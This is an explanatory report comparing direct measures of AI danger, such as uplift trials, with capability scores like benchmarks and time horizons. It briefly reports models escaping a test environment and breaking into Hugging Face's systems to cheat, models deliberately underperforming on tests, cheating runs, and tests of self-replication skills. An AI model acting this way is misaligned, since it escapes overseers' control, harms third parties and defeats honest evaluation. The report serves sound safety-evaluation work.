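# Measuring AI danger by uplift and real-world harm, compared with capability scores

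## Direct and indirect measures of AI danger, and what warning time means

AI developers, governments and outside researchers try to judge how close AI systems are to helping cause serious harm, such as a biological attack or a crippling break-in to a computer network. They use two kinds of evidence. The first is capability scores, which record what a model can do on set tasks. These include scores on benchmarks, which are fixed tests with marked answers, and time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that a model completes at a stated success rate. A score used to stand in for danger is called a proxy measure. The second kind is direct measures, which cover harm itself or people's ability to cause it. They include experiments that compare people who have AI with people who don't, the success rates of testers who attack or provoke a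 model, and records of misuse and incidents.

When a developer releases a model that scores higher than its last one, both groups of measures bear on whether serious harm is now closer, and by how much.

### From a score to a harm

Several things have to happen before a capability measured by a test score leads to harm. The model has to give someone useful help, despite any refusals, filters and account bans the developer has put in place. That person has to attempt something harmful. The attempt has to succeed, and it has to hurt people, which depends partly on their defences.

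Benchmarks and time horizons measure capability, which is the start of this chain. A red-team success rate is the share of attempts in which testers get a model to do something it should not do. It bears on the step from capability to help because it shows how often safeguards fail. Uplift trials, which compare people with and without AI, cover the step from help to success. They don't measure how many people would try unprompted, because the organisers recruit the participants. Observed misuse provides some evidence of that, though only from attempts that somebody catches. Incident records begin once harm, or something close to it, has happened.

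The missing number of attempts matters a lot. Suppose a trial finds that AI raises the success rate by five percentage points. That means five more successes a year if 100 people a year make a real attempt, but only one more in ten years if two people a year do.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline for developers, points out that public safety harms often require a chain of tasks, and that models help with only some of them. Suppose a plan has four independent steps, and an unaided person has a 50% chance of succeeding at each. The whole plan then works about 6% of the time. If AI makes one step certain, the chance of success doubles to 12.5%. But if another step needs a material that the person cannot get, the chance is zero however good the AI is.

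Sometimes a model acts alone, without the person that the chain assumes. Carter Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (Center for Strategic and International Studies, 2026) describes a case from July 2026 in which OpenAI models in a cybersecurity test got out of their isolated environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to find information that would help them cheat. Nobody had asked them to attack anyone. In such cases, a score for autonomous work is a much more direct measure of the danger, and a trial of how much the model helps people would miss it.

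### Uplift and how to state it

Uplift is how much better people do a task with AI than with the tools they would otherwise have, such as the internet alone. Suppose 10 of 100 people succeed at a task without AI, and 15 of another 100 succeed with it. Researchers can state the result as a difference of 5 percentage points or as a ratio of 1.5. These can leave very different impressions. A rise from 1 success in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000 is a ratio of 3 but a difference of only 0.2 points, while a rise from 40% to 60% is a ratio of 1.5 and a difference of 20 points. Some studies give the ratio of the odds, where odds are successes divided by failures. The odds ratio in the first example is about 1.6, and the gap between the odds ratio and the plain ratio grows as success becomes more common.

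To credit the AI with those five extra successes, researchers need two groups that are otherwise alike. They choose at random who receives the AI, so skill and motivation even out between the groups on average. The control group, which works without AI, usually keeps basic internet access, according to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations. The standard also notes that control participants can ask a commercial chatbot at home, which blurs the difference between the groups.

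A confidence interval is the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data. For the invented trial, the usual 95% interval runs from about 4 percentage points worse with AI to 14 points better, and the interval for the ratio of success rates runs from about 0.7 to 3.2. This result from 200 people is therefore compatible with both a useless model and one that triples the success rate. With 1,000 people in each group and the same percentages, the interval for the difference narrows to roughly 2 to 8 points better with AI.

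Organizations define "uplift" differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that RAND, a US research institute, uses the word for any gain in human performance from AI, while the UK's AI safety institute ties it to harmful tasks and bad actors. OpenAI rarely uses the term, and when it does, it means the gains of one model version over another. The paper favors "treatment effect" because "uplift" presumes improvement, and AI can also leave people's performance unchanged or make it worse. It also calls for every claim to state the population, the task, the estimated change with its confidence interval, and the comparison. The comparison is easy to overlook, but it matters because a new model may give large uplift over the internet alone and very little over last year's model.

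It is equally unclear what counts as success. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) calls uplift "not well defined" and makes the choice of outcome depend on the kind of attacker under study. For a low-skilled person working alone, the outcome might be finishing the work with poor supplies and no new equipment, but that test would be irrelevant for a funded group.

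### The case for measuring people

Four researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology make the fullest argument for direct measurement in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026). They want safety research to focus less on whether a model ever produces dangerous content and more on whether it increases the harm users can do. They call this "harmful capability uplift", the marginal increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow.

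Their case starts from gaps in current practice. Scores on safety benchmarks tend to rise with general capability, so a developer can present ordinary progress as progress in safety. Models can also deliberately underperform on a public test. Human ratings do not solve these problems, because raters judge text without using it for anything. Google, for example, asked experts to judge a model's answers to 50 adversarial questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Red-team exercises usually end when harmful content appears, and the reports rarely include what a motivated person could have done with a search engine. That last omission looks the most serious, because without a baseline, a model that repeats information from a library book can get the same mark as one that supplies a missing step.

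Developers have written their own commitments in terms of uplift. Vaccaro and colleagues quote OpenAI's promise to track "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices creating biological threats, and Anthropic's promise to identify models that "significantly help" people deploy such weapons. A benchmark score alone cannot show whether a model has crossed such a threshold.

They recommend at least three conditions for an experiment: people with ordinary tools, the AI alone, and people with the AI. If the AI alone does as well as people with it, the people are only passing its answers along. Their main measure, U, is performance with AI divided by performance without it. If nobody succeeds without AI, U is infinite, and they treat this as a sign of a new capability that deserves the highest scrutiny. But in a small trial, U can be infinite even when some people could do the task unaided.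 If 1% of people could, a control group of 25 would still record no successes about 78% of the time.

The published record is thin so far. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine evaluations of AI on harmful tasks. Four give no sample size, four give no figure from which an effect can be calculated, and only one released its data. The ratios they could report range from 0.94, for 15 teams planning biological attacks, to 2.5, for plans to acquire bioweapons with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. All are well below 5, which they give as an example of the smallest effect worth worrying about. That example seems too high for catastrophic harms, since a ratio of 2 would double the number of successes if the number of attempts stayed the same.

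A harder problem, which Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge, is that nobody can ethically ask volunteers to build a weapon. Trials on people measure harm more directly than benchmarks do, but they still have to use safe stand-in tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues propose checking the stand-ins by how well results on one task predict results on similar ones. In an appendix they set a low bar, recommending a minimum correlation of 0.25 between uplift on the safe task and uplift on the real one, which would leave about 94% of the variation unexplained.

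### One model, several distances

Uplift also depends on who is using the model. CSIS describes this in terms of ladders and gates. A gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor, and its height represents how difficult the harm is to cause, not how severe it would be. The ladder is the actor's expertise, money, materials, staff and access. A state or a trained expert already has much of the ladder. AI adds some rungs, such as information, code, plans and troubleshooting, but not others. For example, a model may explain uranium enrichment without supplying the centrifuges.

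A result from August 2026 shows how unevenly AI can help people with different skills and resources. Researchers used AI models trained on genomes to design thousands of candidate bacteriophages, viruses that kill bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300, and 16 worked. The project needed expert staff, specially adapted models, DNA synthesis and extensive laboratory screening, so it represents a new capability for a well-equipped laboratory but is almost no use to a novice. On nuclear weapons, CSIS cites an argument that AI may lower knowledge barriers for states that already have scientists and civilian reactors, though it brings an ordinary person no closer to a bomb. Hacking differs from both because the whole operation takes place on computers, with few physical barriers.

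Gains in planning also may not carry over to laboratory work. CSIS compares two biology studies. In one, non-experts using a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol as people using only the internet. In the other, a laboratory trial with 153 participants, AI had no significant effect on completing the stages of the work.

CSIS therefore wants evaluators to state the harm and the actor, what that actor already has, which bottleneck the model weakens and by how much, which human and physical obstacles remain, and whether defenders gain as well. The scheme contains no numbers, and filling it in would take many separate trials. But it does expose a weakness in any single uplift figure. As *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also points out, the average uplift in a trial can be close to zero while one subgroup gains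 a lot. In the invented trial above, all five extra successes might have come from a few participants with laboratory training, whose results matter most to anyone worried about a skilled insider.

### What starts and stops the clock

Lead time is the time between a usable warning and the harm it warns of. Any estimate of it depends on which measure counts as the warning and which event counts as the harm. In a hypothetical case, a model reaches a worrying benchmark score in January, and in July researchers report clear uplift from a trial. In October a developer catches a user in a serious attempt to cause harm and bans the account. The following March, someone else carries out an attack that injures people. If the attack is the endpoint, the score gave 14 months of warning, the trial eight and the ban five. If the first serious attempt is the endpoint, the score gave nine months, the trial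 three and the ban none.

A trial gives no usable warning until its results reach someone who can act on them, and Vaccaro and colleagues note that large human studies can take months to plan, run and analyse. The laboratory trial that CSIS cited in the second half of 2026 had tested models from the middle of 2025. A warning also has to come early enough for the response to be completed, and a few months is not always enough. CSIS does not make this point, but it reports that the US government's updated framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA was due in August 2025 and was still unfinished a year later.

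Some warnings have no lead time because the harm never comes. The warning may have been a false alarm, or people may have acted on it in time. These two cases can look the same from the outside, which makes it hard to learn from experience how much notice any measure gives.

### The case for scores

Capability scores are nevertheless cheap, repeatable and available early. A developer can run the same benchmark on each version of a model before release, without recruiting volunteers or designing a harmless substitute for a weapon. Vaccaro and colleagues grant that such tests are "fast, reproducible, and increasingly standardized". Benchmarks are also more mature than uplift studies, and official guidance addressed them first. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was already seeking comments on draft practices for automated benchmark testing in February 2026 (Smith,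 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*). It announced its draft on uplift on November 24 in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where SI is the agency's abbreviation for "super intelligence", and is taking comments until February 22, 2027.

Low scores can be informative as well. The U.S. AI Safety Institute reasons that a model that does badly on one necessary step will probably fail at the whole harmful task, and that failure on a much easier task is evidence against a significant risk. Both inferences hold only if the testers elicited the model's best performance. High scores are harder to interpret. The institute warns that cheap early benchmarks may suggest dangerous capabilities that more realistic tests don't confirm. Scores are therefore better for ruling out danger than for establishing it, but they rule out less as models pass more of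 the tests.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose keeping benchmarks and using the scores to estimate a new model's uplift. They would reserve human trials for spot checks and for estimates that cross a preset threshold. This approach first requires calibration, which means running enough human trials to learn what a given score implies about real harm.

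## Capability scores as early indicators

Researchers need to know how a score was built before they can calibrate it. Evaluators looking for early signs of danger mostly use scores on subject tests, time horizons, and indices that combine many tests into one number.

### Marks on a subject test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, keeps two private question sets, one in chemistry and one in biology. Each has more than 280 open-ended questions on experiment design, laboratory technique and general knowledge. People with PhDs or similar experience averaged 48% on the chemistry set and 38% on the biology set.

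AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released up to October 2025. In 2022, models scored 40% below biology experts. They overtook the experts at the start of 2024, and by 2025 the best model scored 60% above them. These percentages are relative to the experts' average score of 38%, so the best model's actual score was only about 61%. On questions about biology experiments that had gone wrong, experts averaged 44% and the best models scored almost 90% higher, or about 83%.

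In one type of longer task that AISI sets, a model writes full instructions for an experiment and AI judges mark them from 1 to 10, where anything below 5 lacks an essential component. Models first wrote feasible instructions in late 2024, and AISI confirmed in a laboratory that some of them were feasible. In mid-2025, models began to beat experts at diagnosing laboratory problems from images. But they still struggled to design a plasmid, a ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, from start to finish. They sometimes found the right sequences but failed to put them in the right order.

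High scores on parts of a task don't guarantee success on the whole task. Models had been outperforming experts at troubleshooting since mid-2024, but AI made no significant difference in the 153-person laboratory trial.

### Time horizons

A mark of 61% means little outside the test that produced it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, uses human working time as its unit instead. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure, and METR, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, sets out the procedure:

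1. Staff collect self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with results that a program can check.
2. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks. The time for each task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, a kind of average that one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary one. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
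3. The model attempts each task six times, using software that gives it tools. Staff look for runs in which it cheated and rescore them.
4. Staff fit a curve to the results and read off the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

The curve has this form:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If a model has a horizon of five hours and b is 0.86, it would complete about 80% of one-hour tasks and 12% of 50-hour tasks. The example is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were about one-fifth as long as 50% horizons.

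A model's chance of success can vary widely among tasks at its 50% horizon. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone using it for harm could not count on repeated attempts to complete the tasks it always failed.

An evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, compared with months for a large human trial. But METR has struggled to measure the most capable models with its existing tasks. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gives time horizons in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because few of the tasks were long enough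 to show where the model would start to fail. In May 2026 METR added a notice that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

METR has since expanded the suite with much longer tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on November 20, reports the results. According to press coverage summarised in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and horizons double about every 3.6 months. The doubling time in the original 2025 paper was seven months. At that rate, the horizon grows about 3.3-fold in a year, compared with about tenfold at the newer rate.

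The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their level. METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, although some tasks had few or no successful attempts. ErnestScribbler, a pseudonymous analyst, allowed for this uncertainty in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons changed much more. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error in the human times could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. Most human times in the new, longer suite are estimates, so this problem has probably grown. METR's modelling choices also affect the horizons. Correcting one mistake in March cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

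Models have also improved steeply at autonomous work in AISI's tests. In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 5% of software tasks that would take an expert at least an hour, and by mid-2025 they completed over 40%. AISI also tests skills that a model would need to copy itself onto other computers without permission. Success on 11 simplified tasks of this kind rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% in summer 2025. The models did best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to copy themselves and keep their access. AISI thought they were unlikely to complete the whole sequence in the real world.

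### An index of hacking ability

A composite index puts models tested on different benchmarks on one scale. The method is similar to the one used to mark exams in which candidates answer different questions. The analyst estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, choosing the values that best reproduce all the known scores. A moderate score on a hard benchmark can therefore count for more than a high score on an easy one.

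Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes a general index called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra currently lead it. However, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested both models and four others on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met Epoch AI's standard for its staff.

In June 2026 Epoch AI applied the same approach to hacking. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examines whether Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected organisations in April because of its hacking ability, was a large advance over earlier models. Epoch AI separates two skills that an attacker needs: finding a flaw in software, and exploiting it to make the software do something it shouldn't. The index combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploitation.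 Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap slightly, but Anthropic's own tests on real software also showed a large improvement in exploitation.

Some observers missed the jump because they compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview, or used benchmarks on which both models already scored near the maximum. The gap became clear only when researchers released harder tests.

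The evidence on finding flaws is much weaker, because models already scored near the maximum on every benchmark for it. Serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 large organisations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for such searches, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, but curl is only one project and other AI tools had already searched it. Epoch AI concludes that the model's practical advantage in finding flaws is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious.

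AISI's results on multi-step attacks support the same conclusion. In its 2025 data, the best models completed half of apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from under 9% in late 2023, and one model had completed an expert-level task for the first time. The length of hacking task that models could complete was doubling at least every eight months. But when AISI tested models in a cyber range, a simulated network that they had to break into step by step, they rarely got beyond the first of the three stages it reported. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* then reported significant improvement on such simulations. Mythos Preview completed a range called Cooling Tower from start to finish in three of ten attempts, which no other model had done.

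Epoch AI had to leave that result out of its index because AISI had not published the average number of steps completed. An index can therefore miss the evidence most relevant to harm because that evidence was published in a format the index can't use.

### What low scores used to rule out

A high score shows that a model can perform at least that well on similar tasks, unless it cheated or its training data included the answers. A low score can help rule out danger, as the U.S. AI Safety Institute reasoned, but only while the test is hard enough for models to fail.

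A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum achievable score that the test no longer separates them. That maximum may be well below 100%. For the ExploitGym benchmark, the designers estimated that only 60% to 70% of the flaws allowed the kind of takeover that models had to achieve, so Epoch AI treated 65% as full marks.

Once models saturate a benchmark, developers can no longer cite low scores as evidence that the models lack dangerous abilities. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7, it said that a biology benchmark had become saturated and could no longer rule out dangerous ability. According to Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Anthropic did not repeat this statement for its Claude 4 models and said only that they were below the threshold. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat experts on three of four biology tests and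 did well on the fourth, which OpenAI said was approaching saturation. OpenAI still placed the model just below its high-risk threshold. It may have had good reasons, but the scores did not support that conclusion, and Stein-Perlman objects that the company never explained how it had reached it.

Writing a harder test only partly solves the problem. It can show which of two strong models is better, as the new hacking benchmarks did for Mythos Preview. But it can rule out danger only if the harm requires the harder skill. A model that fails at research-level biology could still help a novice who mainly needs ordinary troubleshooting. Tests of whole operations are more useful, and models still score well below the maximum on some of them. On CyScenarioBench, where a model must complete an entire hacking task, Claude Mythos 5 succeeded in 36.7% of runs and Claude Opus 4.8 in 16.6%, while Google's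 Gemini 3 Pro scored zero.

### Weak elicitation

Low scores also mislead when testers fail to bring out a model's full ability. Stein-Perlman gives several examples from 2025 and earlier. Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for a model on part of an AI research benchmark, but METR had got 0.51 from the same model. Meta reported weak results on some hacking tests, but other researchers using better methods raised the score on one set from 5% to 100%. Meta's model was not dangerous, but the company was wrong to argue that its tests had ruled out danger. Stein-Perlman says he cherry-picked these cases because companies publish too little for a systematic check, but they still show that the errors can be enormous.

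AISI staff spent two weeks improving the instructions and tools around one model, which raised its success rate on hacking tasks by nearly ten percentage points. The improved setup also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the text budget the unoptimised setup needed. Attackers can make such improvements after a model's release, so a score from launch day is a lower limit on what the model can do.

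Scores also depend on how many attempts the model is allowed. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on an AI research test, and then about 0.72 when it allowed the model several attempts. The higher figure is the better guide when failed attempts have no consequences, as when someone tests an exploit on their own computer. When each failure uses up scarce materials or alerts the defenders, the model's reliability matters more, and average scores are a poor measure of it. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time, because measuring it would require many more very short tasks.

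### Narrow tests and messy work

Benchmarks that developers present as safety tests have further problems. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), Yu, Engelmann and colleagues reviewed 210 of them, covering subjects such as bias, toxic language and resistance to harmful requests. Of these, 170 (81%) used fixed triggers to test only risks that the designers already knew about. Another 33 searched for new examples of familiar risks, and only two looked for risks that nobody had foreseen. Pass-or-fail rates were the main or only measure in 166 of the benchmarks (79%), so a rude remark and help with a weapon could count equally. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those included a justification for the levels chosen.

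The 81% figure is a weak criticism, because a fixed test can hardly cover a risk that nobody has imagined, and a test for a known danger such as a biological attack is still worth having. The lack of severity measures is a more serious fault for anyone trying to estimate harm. Both criticisms apply more to benchmarks that count refusals than to AISI's laboratory tasks, which have graded marks and expert comparisons.

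Time horizons have a different weakness, because they are measured on tasks much tidier than real work. The November update added tasks that call for judgement, such as designing a new AI evaluation, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The same week, OpenAI reported that its models did worse on tasks from its own employees than on METR's original suite. The investor Ramez Naam used internal data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind to estimate the time horizon for real work at an 80% success rate. His estimates were about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, as Faisal reports. Extrapolations from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher.

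A long time horizon on METR's software tasks is much weaker evidence about biological attacks than about computer break-ins. Breaking into a computer resembles these tasks because the attacker can usually tell at once whether it worked. A biological attack would involve slow, ambiguous results and a lot of judgement.

### Scores that rise together

The best defence of crude scores is that different abilities tend to improve together. METR found similar exponential growth in time horizons in other fields, although the lengths of the horizons differed widely. AISI saw rapid gains in every field it tested. Growth in time horizons sped up around 2024, at about the same time as growth in Epoch AI's general index, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 analysis. If this pattern holds, a jump in a general score is a reason to look for a jump in dangerous skills, even when nobody has tested them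 yet.

Almost every score has risen since 2022, however, so any two will appear related over time. A better test is whether the model that leads in software also leads in biology among models released in the same month. The pattern also has exceptions: Mythos Preview was better at hacking than the earlier hacking trend suggested, models have lagged at work that needs judgement, and AISI found almost no relation between a model's capability and its resistance to attack.

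Equal steps on a capability score also don't represent equal increases in ability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI works like a thermometer, where each degree is the same amount of extra heat. The time horizon is an example. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people two minutes were almost as hard for the models as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Danger may also rise unevenly along the scale. If an attack takes a skilled person 20 hours, going from a ten-hour horizon to a 20-hour one could matter far more than going from one hour to two.

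## How uplift trials work, and trials using written biology tasks

An uplift trial compares what people achieve with and without a model, so it needs no scale of AI ability. But the result applies only to the people, tools and tasks the organisers chose, and different choices can make the same model look useless or alarming. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people about the problems they meet when running such trials (an RCT is a randomised controlled trial). The 16 studies they discussed had a median of 110 participants, and six were on biology. Only one interviewee worked for an AI company, so the findings may apply less well to developers' own trials.

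### Choosing people, tools and tasks

Real attackers don't volunteer for uplift trials, so researchers use students or professionals with quite different motives. Specialists can also be too expensive to recruit, which led one interviewee who studied legal work to use law students instead of practising lawyers.

Participants also differ in how well they use AI. An interviewee from an AI company expected a complete newcomer to gain little from a model, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of practice. Organisers can train everyone first, recruit only experienced users, or balance experience between the groups, depending on what they want to know. A trial with untrained users estimates how much the model helps people today. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much it will help in a few years, when people have learned to use it better. Another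 interviewee complained that studies often fail to distinguish current from future help.

The control group should have the tools that people would otherwise use, but those are getting harder to define. Search engines now show AI summaries, and programmers had automatic code completion long before they had chatbots. Some trials allow only basic internet search, while others allow specialist software or advice from human experts. Giving the control group more help usually reduces the measured uplift.

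Organisers must also decide whether to leave the model's safeguards on. A trial of the public version measures how much help an ordinary user can get despite refusals. A trial with safeguards removed measures how much the model could help someone who bypassed them or stole the model. Low uplift from a public model could therefore mean either that it lacks useful knowledge or that it often refuses.

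Time limits matter because a model might help participants little in an afternoon but a lot over a week. Developers' published reports often omit the time limit. One interviewee said it was hard to tell from the reports whether participants had a day or a week, or even whether they took a multiple-choice exam.

Graders must be able to mark the outcome, so a trial usually studies only one route to a harmful goal. Finding no uplift on that route doesn't rule out uplift on others. For long tasks, several interviewees recommended marking each step, because a single pass-or-fail result would hide partial progress. But marks for individual steps can rise even when no one completes the whole task.

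Participants always know whether they have AI, and what they expect of it may affect how hard they try. Organisers can't prevent this, but they can hide from the graders which group wrote each answer.

### Changing models and leaky groups

Unlike a drug in a medical trial, a model can change halfway through a study, because its developer can update it without telling anyone. One interviewee, who was planning a hacking study, noticed that a supposedly unchanged model had begun refusing more requests, and the earlier version was no longer available. If an update reaches everyone at once, the two groups remain comparable, but the result describes a mixture of versions. If it reaches some participants earlier than others, people in the same group are using different versions. Developers could solve this by guaranteeing researchers a fixed version for the length of the study.

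Another problem is leakage, where control participants secretly use AI or pick up tips from people who have it. Suppose AI raises the success rate from 10% to 30%, and a quarter of the control group cheats. The control group's success rate becomes 15%, and the measured uplift falls from 20 percentage points to 15. Organisers can hand out restricted laptops, keep the groups apart, or offer an amnesty after the trial so that participants who cheated admit it and researchers can exclude their results. Paying for good performance makes participants more like motivated attackers, but it also gives the control group a reason to cheat.

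If researchers compare each new model with the tools that were normal the year before, each model's uplift can look small even when the total change over several years is large. An interviewee called this the "boiling frog" problem. To address it, Anthropic judges uplift against what people could do with the tools of 2023, before models were very useful for this work.

Testing each new model also requires new participants, who may by then be better at using AI. Paskov and colleagues recommend basing policy on several studies with different designs.

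### The 2024 studies

RAND and OpenAI published early trials of whether AI helps people plan biological attacks in 2024, and neither found significant uplift. In RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest), 36 people, from novices to experts, wrote plans for attacks. Plans made with one AI model scored slightly lower than those made with the internet alone, and plans made with a second model scored slightly higher.

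OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 people with PhDs and 50 students, and reported the results in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*. On a ten-point scale, access to GPT-4 raised the PhD group's scores by 0.88 points for accuracy and 0.82 for completeness. The students' scores rose by 0.25 for accuracy and 0.41 for completeness.

RAND used public models, and participants had trouble with refusals. OpenAI supplied a research version of GPT-4 with weaker safeguards. Refusals could therefore explain RAND's result, but they are less likely to explain OpenAI's.

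The more likely explanation for OpenAI's result is that the trial was too small to detect a modest effect. A trial that splits 50 people evenly into two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations, which statisticians usually call large, and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller. All of OpenAI's uplift estimates were positive, and people with more training seemed to gain more. Both studies tested models that are now several generations old, so their results are not evidence that current models are harmless.

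### Novices on eight sets of tasks

Models from 2025 gave novices much more help with written work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. "Dual-use" knowledge can serve good or harmful ends, and "in silico" means on a computer. Participants worked on eight sets of tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI could consult several leading public models with their safeguards on, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4. The control group could use the internet but had to avoid AI search summaries.

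The researchers ran two experiments. In the first, ten people without a science background answered short questions from six of the eight sets over two months, using AI on some tasks and only the internet on others. Having each person work both ways reduces the effect of differences in ability, but the results on those six sets come from only ten people. The other 47 participants had science backgrounds and could program. Most did one long design or coding task, and the researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without AI.

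According to the paper's summary, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as the control group (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy itself was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, or roughly 3.5 times as high, so novices with AI still got most of the answers wrong. The effect is large, and would be substantial even at the low end of the interval.

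The AI group did better on seven of the eight sets. It averaged 41% on questions about human pathogens, against the control group's 10%, and 28% on a virology troubleshooting test, against 5%. The exception was a long virology design task, where people with AI scored 53% and people without it scored 58%. The researchers had given every participant the most important scientific paper for that task, which left much less searching that AI might have sped up. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help. The result is therefore poor evidence that AI is useless for long projects. The study's largest gap came from the other set of long tasks. On one coding task in that set, people with AI averaged 78% and people without it averaged 17%.

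Zhang and colleagues had expert scores for four of the sets, and novices with AI beat the experts on three. The novices scored 28% against the experts' 22% on virology troubleshooting, and 41% against 31% on human pathogens. The experts did better on molecular biology, scoring 33% against the novices' 25%. The experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so some of the novices' lead may come from having more time.

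More surprisingly, models working alone often outscored novices using AI. On molecular biology, the best model scored 49%, about twice the score of novices using AI. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research, the model scored 61% and novices with AI scored 42%. Novices with AI beat every model on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, scoring 28% against the best model's 21%, but a few participants had found some of those questions online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on that set early.

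Novices with AI evidently did not use some of the models' correct answers. Most of them tried to check what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Measured uplift could therefore grow as people learn when to trust the models, even if the models do not improve. A trial of novices who use AI badly may underestimate how much the same model would help a more practised user.

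Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty in getting past safeguards, and conclude that current protections hardly reduce misuse. That conclusion is too strong, because the participants were answering test questions, and there is less reason for a model to refuse those than a request for help with an attack. Some participants may also have had problems they didn't mention.

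### Anthropic's trials

Developers also run their own trials and report them in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. In 2025 Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten contractors up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring bioweapons, according to *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte marked the plans. Zhang and colleagues note that these trials contributed to Anthropic's decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections. In July 2025 the institute listed no uplift trials for the six other developers it covered, so it evidently did not count OpenAI's 2024 study.

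Anthropic ran a more demanding trial for Claude Mythos Preview. Biologists with PhDs but no background in bioweapons or defence had 16 hours over three days to write a complete laboratory protocol for recreating a virus. Graders used a 96-point mark scheme and looked for 18 possible critical failures, any of which would make the procedure fail. Six people had only the internet, ten had Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve had Mythos Preview without safeguards. Anthropic also ran Mythos Preview on the task five times with no person involved.

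People with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than the internet-only group. They averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for people with Opus 4.6. The model working alone averaged 4.0. Nobody wrote a complete protocol, and the best attempt with either model had two critical failures. Anthropic had said beforehand that it would consider an average below 1.8 notable.

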